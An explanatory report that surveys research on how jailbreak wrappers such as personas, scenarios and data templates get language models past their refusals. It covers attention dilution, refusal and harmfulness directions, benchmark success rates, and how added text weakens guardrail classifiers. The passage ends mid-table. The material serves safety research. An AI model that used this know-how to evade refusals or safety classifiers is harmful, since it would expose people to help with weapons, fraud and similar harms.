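# How Framing and Wrapper Text Affect a Language Model's Attention to Harmful Requests

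## What is a wrapper, and how does a model read one?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers turn one into a chat assistant by training it further on conversations, and part of that training teaches it to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or defrauding someone. But a model that refuses a plainly typed request sometimes answers it in full when the same words appear inside a story, a role or a larger task. Researchers call a prompt that gets past a model's refusals a *jailbreak*.

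One explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which one part of a text influences how a model processes another part. In this explanation, the surrounding text draws attention away from the harmful words, so the harm has less influence when the model begins its answer. In other explanations, the model detects the harm well enough, but something later in the process fails. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a few terms for prompts and a basic understanding of how a model processes them.

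### Wrappers and their parts

A *wrapper* is text around a request that leaves the request itself readable. The *core request* is the request as it would stand alone. This report concerns harmful core requests, but a harmless one can show the structure. A user might wrap the question "How do I bake a sourdough loaf?" by casting the model as the head baker of a village shop in 1890, setting a scene in which an apprentice has an hour before opening, and asking for numbered steps in the baker's voice. The original question still appears word for word in the prompt.

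*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divides a role-play wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a closing block. The persona comes before the request and gives the model an identity. The scenario frames the request as part of some situation. The closing block contains the task, its rules and the output format. Some wrappers consist of little more than a task, such as completing a data file in which the harmful question is one entry.

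Other jailbreaks work differently from wrappers. An *encoding* hides the words of the request, for example by writing them in Base64 (a scheme that turns any data into a string of letters and digits) or by inserting invisible characters between the letters. A model may answer harmlessly only because it failed to decode the text. A *machine-optimised suffix* leaves the request readable but adds a string, usually gibberish to a person, that a search program found by trial and error. Wrappers differ from both because they consist entirely of ordinary language. A result about suffixes may not carry over to wrappers, so researchers need to test it on wrappers too. Other attacks reword the request itself. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), a paper on defences, separates these from wrappers, sorting its twelve template-based attacks into six "wrapper" and six "re-writer"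 attacks.

"Wrapper" has a narrower meaning elsewhere. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into four families by how they alter the prompt. It uses "wrappers" for containers in data or document formats such as JSON and Markdown, and groups these with encodings. It puts personas and multi-rule templates in a second family and scenario framing in a third. Wrappers in the wider sense used here therefore fall into three of the four families.

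### How much difference wrappers make

That taxonomy is the basis for the largest recent comparison, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They then applied known types of jailbreak to the requests and sent them again. An ensemble of language models graded the answers as safe or unsafe, using the same standard for both conditions.

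| Condition | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 11.08% |
| All attacks together | 18.65% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (data or document containers) | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct overrides, and two categories of surface perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% |

The two categories closest to wrappers in the wider sense thus produced more than twice as many unsafe answers as attacks that disguise the words or order the model to ignore its rules. The rate of unsafe answers rose most steeply for topics where models had most reliably refused plain requests. It went from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. It fell slightly for sexual content, which had the highest initial rate.

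These results describe attacks at close to their most effective, because before the main run the team tried several settings of each attack on about fifteen other requests and kept those that succeeded most often. The team also chose requests that most models in a screening round handled safely but at least two did not, so they aren't a random sample of harmful requests. The eleven attacks are spread over seven reported categories, so at least three categories include only one attack. An eighth category, which covers deceptive framing of content and would also count as wrapping, was dropped because the graders could not handle it.

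The differences between models are as large as those between attacks. The three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often under attack than without it, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer. Maple and colleagues list possible reasons, including that these larger models detect the jailbreak, fail to follow the transformed prompt, or produce output that the graders misread. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

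Grading is the least reliable part of the measurement. Checked against human labels, the graders passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second figure can't hold across the whole benchmark, because it would push every measured unsafe rate to at least 37.9%, and all the rates in the table are lower. Presumably the human-labelled answers were harder to judge than the typical refusal, which means a simple adjustment can't correct the table. If answers in a narrative voice or an odd format confuse the graders more than others, part of the lead of role-play and containers could be grading error. The table suggests a ranking, but its exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

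The benchmark also leaves out closed commercial models. For those, the safety organisation FAR.AI estimated what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker who wanted help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) differ by more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Two could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The test was not specific to wrappers, but it shows that susceptibility to jailbreaks varies between models.

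Maple and colleagues explain their results by saying that attacks rewrap a request so that systems "no longer recognize it". This may be right, but their experiment cannot show it, because they graded only the models' responses to prompts. Those responses would look the same whether a model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway.

### How a model reads a prompt

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a token's position is called the *residual stream*. It starts as little more than the identity of the token and gathers information about context as it passes through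 the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Each layer adds to the vectors in two steps. First, *attention heads* working in parallel carry information from one token position to another. Then a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers with 32 heads in each.

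Before a chat model receives a user's message, software places it in a *chat template*, which adds special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn starts. The tokens that open the model's turn, called *assistant-start tokens*, are the last ones the model reads before it writes. They carry no content of their own, so any content in the residual stream at these positions comes from the rest of the prompt. Much of the research on refusal takes its measurements there.

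In these models, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A persona placed before the core request can therefore change how the model represents the request's tokens, but task rules placed after the request cannot. If adding rules at the end turns a refusal into an answer, the change must happen at positions after the request.

What a single head does fits in one formula. In the form that Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, use, and with the softmax written out, the head's output at position $i$ is

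$$
\text{Head}(\mathbf{x}_i)=\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}_j,
\qquad
A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}},
\qquad
s_{ij}=\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_j .
$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the two $W$s are tables of numbers fixed in training. (Actual models also rescale the vectors and the scores, which changes nothing below.) The *query-key* part, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head reads from by giving every earlier position a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The *value-output* part, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from those positions into the residual stream.

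The *attention share* of the core request is the sum of the weights $A_{ij}$ over the request's tokens. Since the weights add up to one, adding tokens to the prompt reduces the share left for the request. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, each with a score of 2, and there are no other tokens to attend to. Its share is 100%. Now add 180 tokens of bland text, each with a score of 0. The request's scores stay the same, but its share drops to $20e^2/(20e^2+180)$, or about 45%. This loss from adding neutral text is *dilution*. If the 180 tokens are instead wrapper tokens that also score 2, the share falls to 10%. The further drop, from 45% to 10%, is *redirection*, the loss beyond what neutral text of the same length would cause. Any long prompt causes dilution, so the claim that wrappers draw attention away is interesting mainly if it means redirection.

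A lot of information can get through even when the request receives a low share of attention. A head's output depends on the content it copies as well as on the attention weights, so a small weight on a vector with a strong harm-related component can contribute more than a large weight on a neutral one. Information can also travel in stages, because a head in an early layer may copy something about the request to a wrapper token, and a later head may pick it up from there. In that case, the assistant-start tokens receive information about the request while their measured attention to it is close to zero.

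### Reading and editing internal activity

To find out what a model registers, researchers look for patterns in the residual stream. The simplest method takes two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, runs the model on both, and averages the states at a chosen layer and position. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction,

$$
\mathbf{r}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}} .
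$$

We can then measure how far a new prompt's state extends along $\mathbf{r}$. A large value means the state resembles the harmful set's states in this one respect.

The best-known result of this method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took such differences between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens after the instruction. For each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they then selected the candidate direction that best controlled refusal on a further set of instructions. When they removed this direction throughout the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that they might be dangerous.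 Since the edits changed behaviour both ways, the direction is more than a by-product of refusal.

Arditi and colleagues concede that their "refusal direction" might equally represent harm or danger, because the harmful prompts in their data were also the ones the model refused. Yin and colleagues treat a single direction as a first approximation, because later work has described richer sets of directions that also govern refusal. The subtraction also picks up any difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues reduce this problem by writing, for every harmful request, a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output.

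A *linear probe*, a tool used throughout this research, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict some property of the prompt, such as whether it is harmful. They often score it by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A good score shows that the internal states contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A poor score may only mean that the information is there in a more complicated form.

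Researchers use *ablation* to test what depends on a component. They remove the output of a head, an MLP or a direction, leave everything else running, and see what changes. If removing a few heads stops the model from refusing, refusal depended on those heads under those conditions, but real wrappers do not necessarily work by disabling the same heads. Ablation can also put a model into states that no prompt would produce, so careful researchers compare the results with those from removing randomly chosen components.

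*Activation patching* copies activity from one run of the model into another. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, run the same request with and without one part of a wrapper. They save the states at the assistant-start tokens from the run without that part and insert them into the run with it. If the refusal returns, the difference in those states was enough to affect whether the model refuses. They also copy states in the other direction to test whether the wrapper's states can undo a refusal. Of the three tools, this one is the most directly relevant to wrappers because the inserted activity comes from a real prompt.

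### Attention, recognition, refusal and the answer

Discussions of jailbreaks often conflate four things. *Attention to the request* is the weight that attention heads place on its tokens. *Internal recognition of harm* means that the model's internal states separate harmful requests from harmless ones, by a pattern called the harmfulness representation. "Recognition" here does not imply awareness. The *refusal signal* is the activity that makes the model refuse, and it is strongest just before the model answers. The *answer* is what the user gets. In a plain refusal, attention heads place weight on the request, the model's internal states mark it as harmful, the refusal signal rises and the model declines, but each of the four can change without the others.

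The formula separates how much a head attends to a token from what it copies. A head can give the core request the same share of attention in two prompts but copy different content from it, because a persona at the start has changed the states of the request's tokens. The model may also still recognize a harmful request when the share falls, since recognition may happen at the request's own tokens, before any later token attends to them. Only measurement can show whether wrappers lower the share in practice, and whether they lower it by more than dilution would.

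In experiments, a model's recognition of harm does not always match whether it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction in a model's internal states that represents harmfulness and is distinct from the one for refusal. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction led the model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgment of harm. They also found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgment that a request is harmful. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they note that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

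The pattern also varies with the type of attack. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that had drawn out harmful answers. Persona prompts left the harmfulness direction active and suppressed the refusal direction, while prompts that disguised the request as code suppressed both. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active before the answer began. The model complied anyway, so an active refusal signal, at least as this method measures it, does not guarantee a refusal. Signs that the model recognized the harm could also be missing while it read the prompt and appear once it was writing the harmful text.

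The answer needs its own measurement because a model that stops refusing may still ramble, misunderstand the task, or stay in character and offer nothing useful. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore label each response as a refusal, as *harmful compliance* (an answer that gives the harmful content asked for), or as something else. The graders of the MLCommons benchmark score whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable separately from whether it gives practical help, since a response can condemn an act and still explain how to carry it out.

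## Does wrapper text draw attention away from the request?

Information about the request can reach the assistant-start tokens only through attention heads. Under the attention explanation, refusal depends on some of these heads attending to the harmful words. If the wrapper is long enough, or its tokens score highly enough, it would take most of those heads' attention weight. Too little information about the harm would then reach the assistant-start tokens to trigger a refusal, even though all the harmful words are still in the prompt.

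The idea that wrapper text draws attention away from the request involves no mechanism beyond the softmax. It would explain why stories, personas and data templates can have the same effect despite having little in common. If it is right, wrapping a request should lower the request's share of attention by more than dilution alone would, which anyone with an open-weight model can check.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of this idea in *Feint and Attack*. They measured how much attention Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B gave to sensitive verbs and nouns in prompts from five jailbreak methods, and the more successful methods generally left less attention on those words. On Llama-2-7B, the attention score fell from 0.0096 for the least successful method to 0.0053 for the most successful, while the success rate rose from 28% to 72%. But there are only five data points, and the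 relation is uneven. Most of the rise in success, from 30% to 69%, came as attention fell only from 0.0089 to 0.0087, and the much larger drop to 0.0053 added only three percentage points. Success rose more steadily when GPT-4o judged the answers. Pu and colleagues also did not control for length, and longer prompts would leave less attention on the sensitive words whatever else they contained.

### What length alone does

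Wrapper length alone could greatly reduce the request's share of attention. Suppose a request has 20 tokens, the chat template has 10, and a head gives every token the same score, or *logit*. The request gets 20/30 of the attention, or 67%. Adding 200 wrapper tokens with the same score reduces that share to 20/230, or 8.7%. The new share divided by the old one gives an *attention rate* of 0.13, so the request has lost 87% of its original attention even though no wrapper token scores higher than a request token.

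For $R$ request tokens, $T$ template tokens and $W$ added tokens, all with equal logits,

$$
\text{share}=\frac{R}{R+T+W},\qquad
\text{attention rate}=\frac{R+T}{R+T+W},\qquad
\Delta=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{W}{T}\right).
$$

The last quantity, $\Delta$, is the amount that would have to be added to every request token's logit to restore the request's original share of attention. It is the solution to $Re^{\Delta}/(Re^{\Delta}+T+W) = R/(R+T)$.

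| Added tokens | Request's share | Attention rate | Logit increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 22% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 200 | 8.7% | 0.13 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.03 | 4.62 |

The share falls quickly with length, but the logit increase needed to restore it grows only logarithmically. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule: one relevant token among N needs a logit advantage on the order of log N to keep its share. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) attributes the problem to "near-tie" distractors, irrelevant tokens that score almost as high as the relevant one. The share a request loses therefore depends on how much higher the head scores it than everything else. If a head scored each request token 6 above all other tokens, the same 200 wrapper tokens would lower the request's share only from 99.9% to 97.5%.

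In at least one setting, real models on average behave fairly close to the equal-logit case, rather than like the sharp head. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on controlling long generated texts, tracked how much attention went to a fixed opening passage as the model wrote more text after it. The attention declined roughly in inverse proportion to the total length, as equal logits would predict.

The assumption of equal logits fails badly for the first token, however. Many heads place most of their weight there regardless of what the token is, a pattern researchers call an *attention sink*. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in ordinary web text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that the sink effectively turns a head off.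 The first token's value vector, which determines what a head copies from it, is small, so a head that attends mostly to that token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. One head they examined in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mostly to the first token.

An attention sink can reduce the proportion of its attention that a request loses to wrapper text. Suppose the first of the ten template tokens takes 80% of a head's attention when the request stands alone, and the other 29 tokens share the rest equally. The request then gets 13.8%. If 200 wrapper tokens are added and no score changes, the request's share falls to 5.8%. That is an attention rate of 0.42, compared with 0.13 without a sink, because most of the weight that goes to the wrapper comes from the sink. If the sink kept its 80%, the rate would again be 0.13. *Do New Attention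 Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats the sink's share as fixed, but measurements in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) show that sinks tend to weaken as the text gets longer. Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

Models also tend to attend more to the beginning and end of a text than to its middle, whatever those parts contain. *FocuSFT* (2026) uses "attention dilution" more broadly than it is used here, to include both this bias and sinks. In its test of a conventionally fine-tuned model on a 4,096-token sample, only 13.5% of attention went to the content of the context. Task rules placed after the request move it away from the favoured end of the prompt, but neutral text in the same place would do so too. No formula can therefore predict how much dilution a particular wrapper will cause in a particular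 model, so researchers have to measure it by comparing the wrapper with neutral text of the same length in the same positions.

### Dilution in safety classifiers

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested how text length affects guardrails, which are separate models that label a text as safe or unsafe. It placed unsafe texts inside Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the surrounding text neutral, it first removed every passage that any of several guardrails flagged. Across thirteen guardrails, two of them in their stricter setting, the share of unsafe texts caught fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest.

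Chen and colleagues tested whether length itself caused the drop by running a control in which copies of the unsafe text filled the whole space. The share caught then fell only from 85% to 68%. The team also measured attention in six of the guardrails, from the token at which each model makes its decision. As the neutral text grew, attention to the unsafe text shrank by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. In the control, attention to the unsafe text ended higher than it began, so the loss came from the competing text.

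Attention to the unsafe text fell only three- to fivefold as length increased 128-fold, a much smaller drop than equal logits would suggest. This is partly because some heads attend strongly to the unsafe text. The top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received.

Two interventions show that the lost attention affected the verdict. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the unsafe text, the guardrails caught 70.2% of cases, up from 47.8%. Keeping an equal amount of random neutral text instead lowered the figure to 24.0%, so the gain did not come from shortening the input. The researchers then left the input unchanged and multiplied the most selective heads' attention to the unsafe text. At eight times the normal weight, the guardrails caught 6.4 percentage points more cases, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This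 increase was less than a third of the gain from hiding the surrounding text, which suggests that the surrounding text also impairs detection in other ways.

These results don't carry over directly to chat models, because a guardrail only classifies text, whereas a chat model has to decide what to write. Many of the texts are also far longer than a typical role-play prompt. At 1,024 words, a more relevant length, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B caught about 2 percentage points fewer unsafe texts than at 256 words, and LlamaGuard4-12B caught about 30 points fewer. Even neutral text can weaken the detection of harm at lengths that a wrapper could plausibly reach, though in some models it barely does.

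### Attention Slipping

Researchers can measure redirection by dividing the request's share of attention inside the wrapper by its share inside neutral text of the same length and arrangement. A ratio of 1 means length and position explain the whole loss of attention, and a ratio below 1 means the wrapper has redirected attention.

The best evidence that redirection happens comes from Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*. They recorded the attention from the last token of the prompt, at the moment when the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they added up the weights on the request's tokens and compared the total with and without the added context:

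$$
\text{AR}^{(l,h)}=\frac{p^{(l,h)}_{\text{with context}}}{p^{(l,h)}_{\text{without context}}},
\qquad
p^{(l,h)}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{request}}A^{(l,h)}_{n,i}.
$$

Here $n$ is the last position in the prompt. The result is one attention rate per head, and the team reported the distribution of these rates.

The paper's main experiment used machine-optimised suffixes rather than wrappers. It ran a 2,000-step suffix search on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, for each of four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attention rates fell in all four. In Gemma-2-9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end.

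The suffix stayed 60 tokens long and in the same place throughout the search, so length cannot explain this fall in attention, and the first suffix serves as a control for the last. The search objective rewards suffixes that make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. It has no term for attention, so the fall is a by-product of whatever made the suffixes work.

Equal logits predict a rate of about 0.33 for 60 added tokens, but Hu and colleagues found a starting rate of 0.8, so the initial suffix drew much less attention away from the request than its token count implies. A sink could account for most of the gap, since in the example with an 80% sink, 60 neutral tokens would lower the rate only to 0.71. Anyone who used the equal-logit figure as the neutral baseline for Gemma-2-9B would mistake the final rate of 0.3 for ordinary dilution and miss the redirection.

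For other types of prompt, Hu and colleagues had no search path from failure to success, so they built an artificial one. They took a finished jailbreak prompt and replaced a random portion of the context with the placeholder "x", leaving the request unchanged. They used five levels of replacement, from 100% of the context down to none. One method they tested this way evolves prompts in ordinary language, so it is the closest to the wrappers discussed here. Another puts example exchanges before the request. For both methods, in all four models, the attacks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell as the researchers restored more of the original context.

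If each placeholder replaces one token, this procedure keeps the length constant but controls for almost nothing else. A run of x's has no grammar, topic or instructions, and nothing in it relates to the request. Any coherent text, even a recipe, might draw more attention, so the comparison can't show whether the jailbreak context redirects attention because of its jailbreak features or because it is readable. The rise in success is also hard to interpret. Replacing half of a prompt's words with x's destroys its instructions, which would make it fail regardless of attention. The replacement could therefore change both attention and success without either one affecting the other. A better control would replace the context with neutral prose of equal length, or keep the context and swap the harmful request for a harmless one of the same form.

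Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared recognisable jailbreak wrappers with benign ones in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They found that jailbreak wrappers shifted attention from the request's tokens to the wrapper's, but did so equally whether the model complied or refused.

### Attention maps and official-looking documents

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) averaged the attention patterns of three instruction-tuned models over benign prompts and over jailbreak prompts, then subtracted one average from the other. The jailbreaks were mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, with no machine-optimised suffixes, so they resemble wrappers more closely than the prompts in Hu and colleagues' main experiment do. The differences were concentrated in particular parts of the attention patterns, which Kadali and Papalexakis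 describe as "targeted rerouting of attention rather than global disruption".

That description rules out the idea that jailbreaks disrupt attention throughout the model, but the maps provide little information about attention to the request. The benign and jailbreak prompts were separate texts with no core request in common, and Kadali and Papalexakis did not mark where the request was in each jailbreak. Position 40 might hold a word of the request in one prompt and a persona's name in the next. Part of the difference may also come from one set of prompts being longer or more repetitive than the other. Their result is equally compatible with attention moving away from harmful words and with attention moving among the words of the wrapper.

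*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that accept both text and images, keeping each request the same while changing what accompanies it. It combines 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them in text, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction. Averaged over models, the attack success rate was 34.8% with no image, 37.0% with a blank image, 43.2% with a picture of something dangerous and 47.7% with an official-looking authorisation document.

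They then compared the last two conditions inside one model, Gemma-3-12B. At layer 42, where the model's internal states for the two kinds of picture had begun to differ most sharply, the model attended less to the harm-related words in the text when the picture was an authorisation document. Gemma 3 by default encodes every image as the same number of tokens, so a difference in length is an unlikely cause. The change in apparent legitimacy alone appears to have redirected the model's attention.

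But attention to the image was lower too. If the document had drawn attention away from the harmful words, attention to the image tokens should have risen. The lost weight must have gone to other text, the template or a sink. Wang and colleagues suggest that signs of authority put the model into a different state, in which it distributes attention differently. If so, attention may have fallen because the model had already interpreted the situation as legitimate, perhaps in an earlier layer. Their data can't show which happened first, because the team measured attention in one model and did not intervene on it. They also did not make this comparison for the text framings, which changed success rates far more than the pictures did.

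### What the measurements can hide

Wrapper text does draw attention away from the request. Hu and colleagues found this with length held constant, and Gautam and colleagues found it for recognisable jailbreak wrappers. For wrappers in ordinary language, none of these studies has compared the request's share of attention with its share in neutral prose of the same length, so we don't know how much of the shift is dilution and how much is redirection. Even where the measurement is sound, there are reasons to be careful about what a lower attention rate means for the model's behaviour.

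A median over heads can hide changes in the few that refusal may depend on. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. If refusal depended on twenty of them, the median could fall from 0.8 to 0.3 while those twenty attended to the request as much as before, or it could stay the same while they stopped attending to it. This concern is realistic because *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) found that intervening on most heads in a chat model changed its output only slightly, while a small subset had pronounced effects. The mean over heads that Kadali and Papalexakis plotted has the same weakness.

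The attention rate is a ratio, so it also hides how much a head originally attended to the request. A head whose attention to the request drops from 60% to 18% has a rate of 0.3, and so does one that drops from 0.2% to 0.06%, even though the second head barely attended to the request to begin with. Because sinks absorb so much of the total attention, a large model may contain many heads like the second, and a median counts each of them as heavily as the few that attend strongly to the request. Reporting the original share beside the rate would show which heads attended substantially to the request before the drop.

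The effect also depends on where the attention goes. Suppose a head moves half of its weight off the request. If that weight goes to the first token, it adds little to the head's output, because that token's value vector is so small. If it goes to the wrapper, the head copies the wrapper's content into the final positions, where it may make the model more likely to answer even if the information about harm arrives intact. The attention rate is the same in both cases, but only the first is starvation in the sense of the original explanation, because the second also gives the model new content.

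Finally, raw attention weights leave out what a head copies. In the simplified networks that *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) analyses, dilution does not necessarily change a layer's output, because added tokens that contribute almost nothing mainly make the output smaller, and the normalisation step that follows can scale it back up. Real wrappers contribute content, so they won't be this harmless, but the example shows that the same loss of attention can have large or negligible effects depending on the value vectors. Multiplying each weight by the vector the head copies and measuring how far the result extends along a harmfulness direction would come closer to the quantity the attention explanation is about.

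## Does lost attention predict which wrapped requests are answered?

Hu and colleagues compared earlier stages of an attack with later ones, so attention and refusal could have fallen together without either causing the other. A sharper test puts many requests that a model normally refuses into the same wrapper. Wrappers often fail, so the model will usually answer some of these requests and still refuse the rest. If lost attention causes the model to answer, the requests it answers should have lost more attention than the ones it refuses.

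This would only be a tendency, since some requests may need less attention than others to trigger a refusal. A positive result would not prove that lost attention causes the model to answer, because a model might both attend less to a mild request and answer it more readily, for reasons unrelated to the wrapper. A negative result would be stronger evidence, as long as the researchers measured attention between the right tokens and in the right heads.

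### Answered and refused requests under the same wrappers

Gautam and colleagues tested a version of this prediction under the name "wrapper leakage". They took 200 requests from AdvBench, combined each with several jailbreak wrappers and two benign ones, and ran the wrapped requests on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A language model labelled each response as complying, refusing or incoherent. For each model, they kept only the requests that it refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen, 130 for Llama and 32 for Mistral.

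They then measured how much the request's tokens attended to the wrapper compared with the request itself. They also measured how evenly each head spread its attention, how much went to the first token or to nearby tokens, and how much the wrapper changed the size of the vectors that heads use to compute their scores and outputs. Harmful wrappers received about as much attention when the model refused as when it complied, and none of the other measures reliably separated the two outcomes.

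This counts against the idea that a model answers whenever a wrapper draws enough attention away from the request. However, Gautam and colleagues measured attention *from* the request's tokens, whereas the attention explanation concerns attention *to* those tokens from the end of the prompt. Their measure reflects how much the text before the request could change the model's representation of it. It leaves out any text after the request, because the request's tokens can't attend to later text. The tokens of two requests could attend equally to their wrappers, yet different amounts of information about each request could reach the assistant-start tokens. The comparison also relied on averages, so it could have missed a difference confined to a few attention heads.

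By contrast, *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful words in the prompt received a smaller share of attention in 42 successful jailbreak attempts than in 58 failed ones. But the study measured attention from the words of the model's output. A refusal often refers back to the request, while a long answer can draw on what the model has already written, so the smaller share could be a result of answering rather than its cause. The successful and failed prompts also differed in wording, which could have affected both attention and the model's response.

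### One prompt, a hundred responses

Requests differ in topic and severity as well as in how much attention they lose. To remove these differences, Gautam and colleagues also took a single request in a single jailbreak wrapper and sampled 100 responses from each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They recorded internal activity at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of each response and trained linear probes to predict whether the response complied or refused.

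The probes worked well for Llama and Gemma, especially on the residual stream and MLP outputs. The signal was strongest in Llama's late layers and Gemma's early to middle layers. It was much weaker in Mistral, but Mistral's responses were too one-sided for that result to mean much.

This design cannot show whether attention to the request matters before the answer begins. All hundred runs use the same prompt and the same model, so they have the same attention weights and internal states at the assistant-start tokens. They first differ when the software picks the first word at random from the model's probabilities, and from then on the model's input includes its own response. Refusals and answers usually differ within ten tokens, so the probes may have detected little more than the text the model had already written.

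Attention could still affect how likely the model is to refuse. Suppose a wrapper lowers the chance of a refusal from 100% to 60% by drawing attention away from the request. Of a hundred responses sampled from the same wrapped prompt, about sixty would refuse and forty would comply, though the model's attention to the prompt would be the same in all of them. The lost attention would have caused the forty answers, but it couldn't be used to predict which responses would comply.

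An experiment on a related attack shows that the state at the end of the prompt affects these odds. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker inserts text to make a model abandon its developer's instructions. They selected prompts for which Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed the inserted text and sometimes resisted it. At layer 24 of 36, they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted. This raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%. Using the average from runs in which the model had obeyed left the chance almost unchanged, at 54%. Comparing different requests, each with its own internal state, is therefore more informative than sampling one prompt repeatedly.

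### Detecting harmful intent and predicting an answer

A measurement that reliably detects harmful intent may still predict poorly which harmful requests a model will answer. A request's intent is the same whichever model receives it, but whether it gets a harmful answer also depends on the model, the sampling method, and who judges the answer.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how closely lost attention matched whether a model answered a request. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and presented each one plain and inside one of five wrappers. Every wrapper contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the wrapper gave no clue about intent. When they gave the same 100 wrapped harmful requests to three models, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful answers to 27, Mistral-7B to 70 and Qwen2.5-7B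 to 10.

Luo and colleagues also wanted an internal score for harmful intent that wouldn't change just because a wrapper moved the place of measurement. They inserted a marker, made of three artificial token vectors, into the system section before the user's message, and recorded the attention from the prompt's last token to this marker in each of 20 heads. A classifier built from many small decision trees turned these readings into a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from another collection, BeaverTails, and it reached an AUROC of 0.985 on unseen prompts from that collection.

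The score measures the last token's attention to the marker, not to the request. It works because the last token has gathered information about the whole prompt before it attends to the marker, and that information affects which earlier tokens it attends to strongly. The marker comes before anything the user writes, so its internal states are the same for every prompt. Any change in the attention it receives must come from the last token or from competition with other tokens.

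The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Luo and colleagues generated all the answers without the marker and used Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model, to classify them as harmful or not.

| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that received a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
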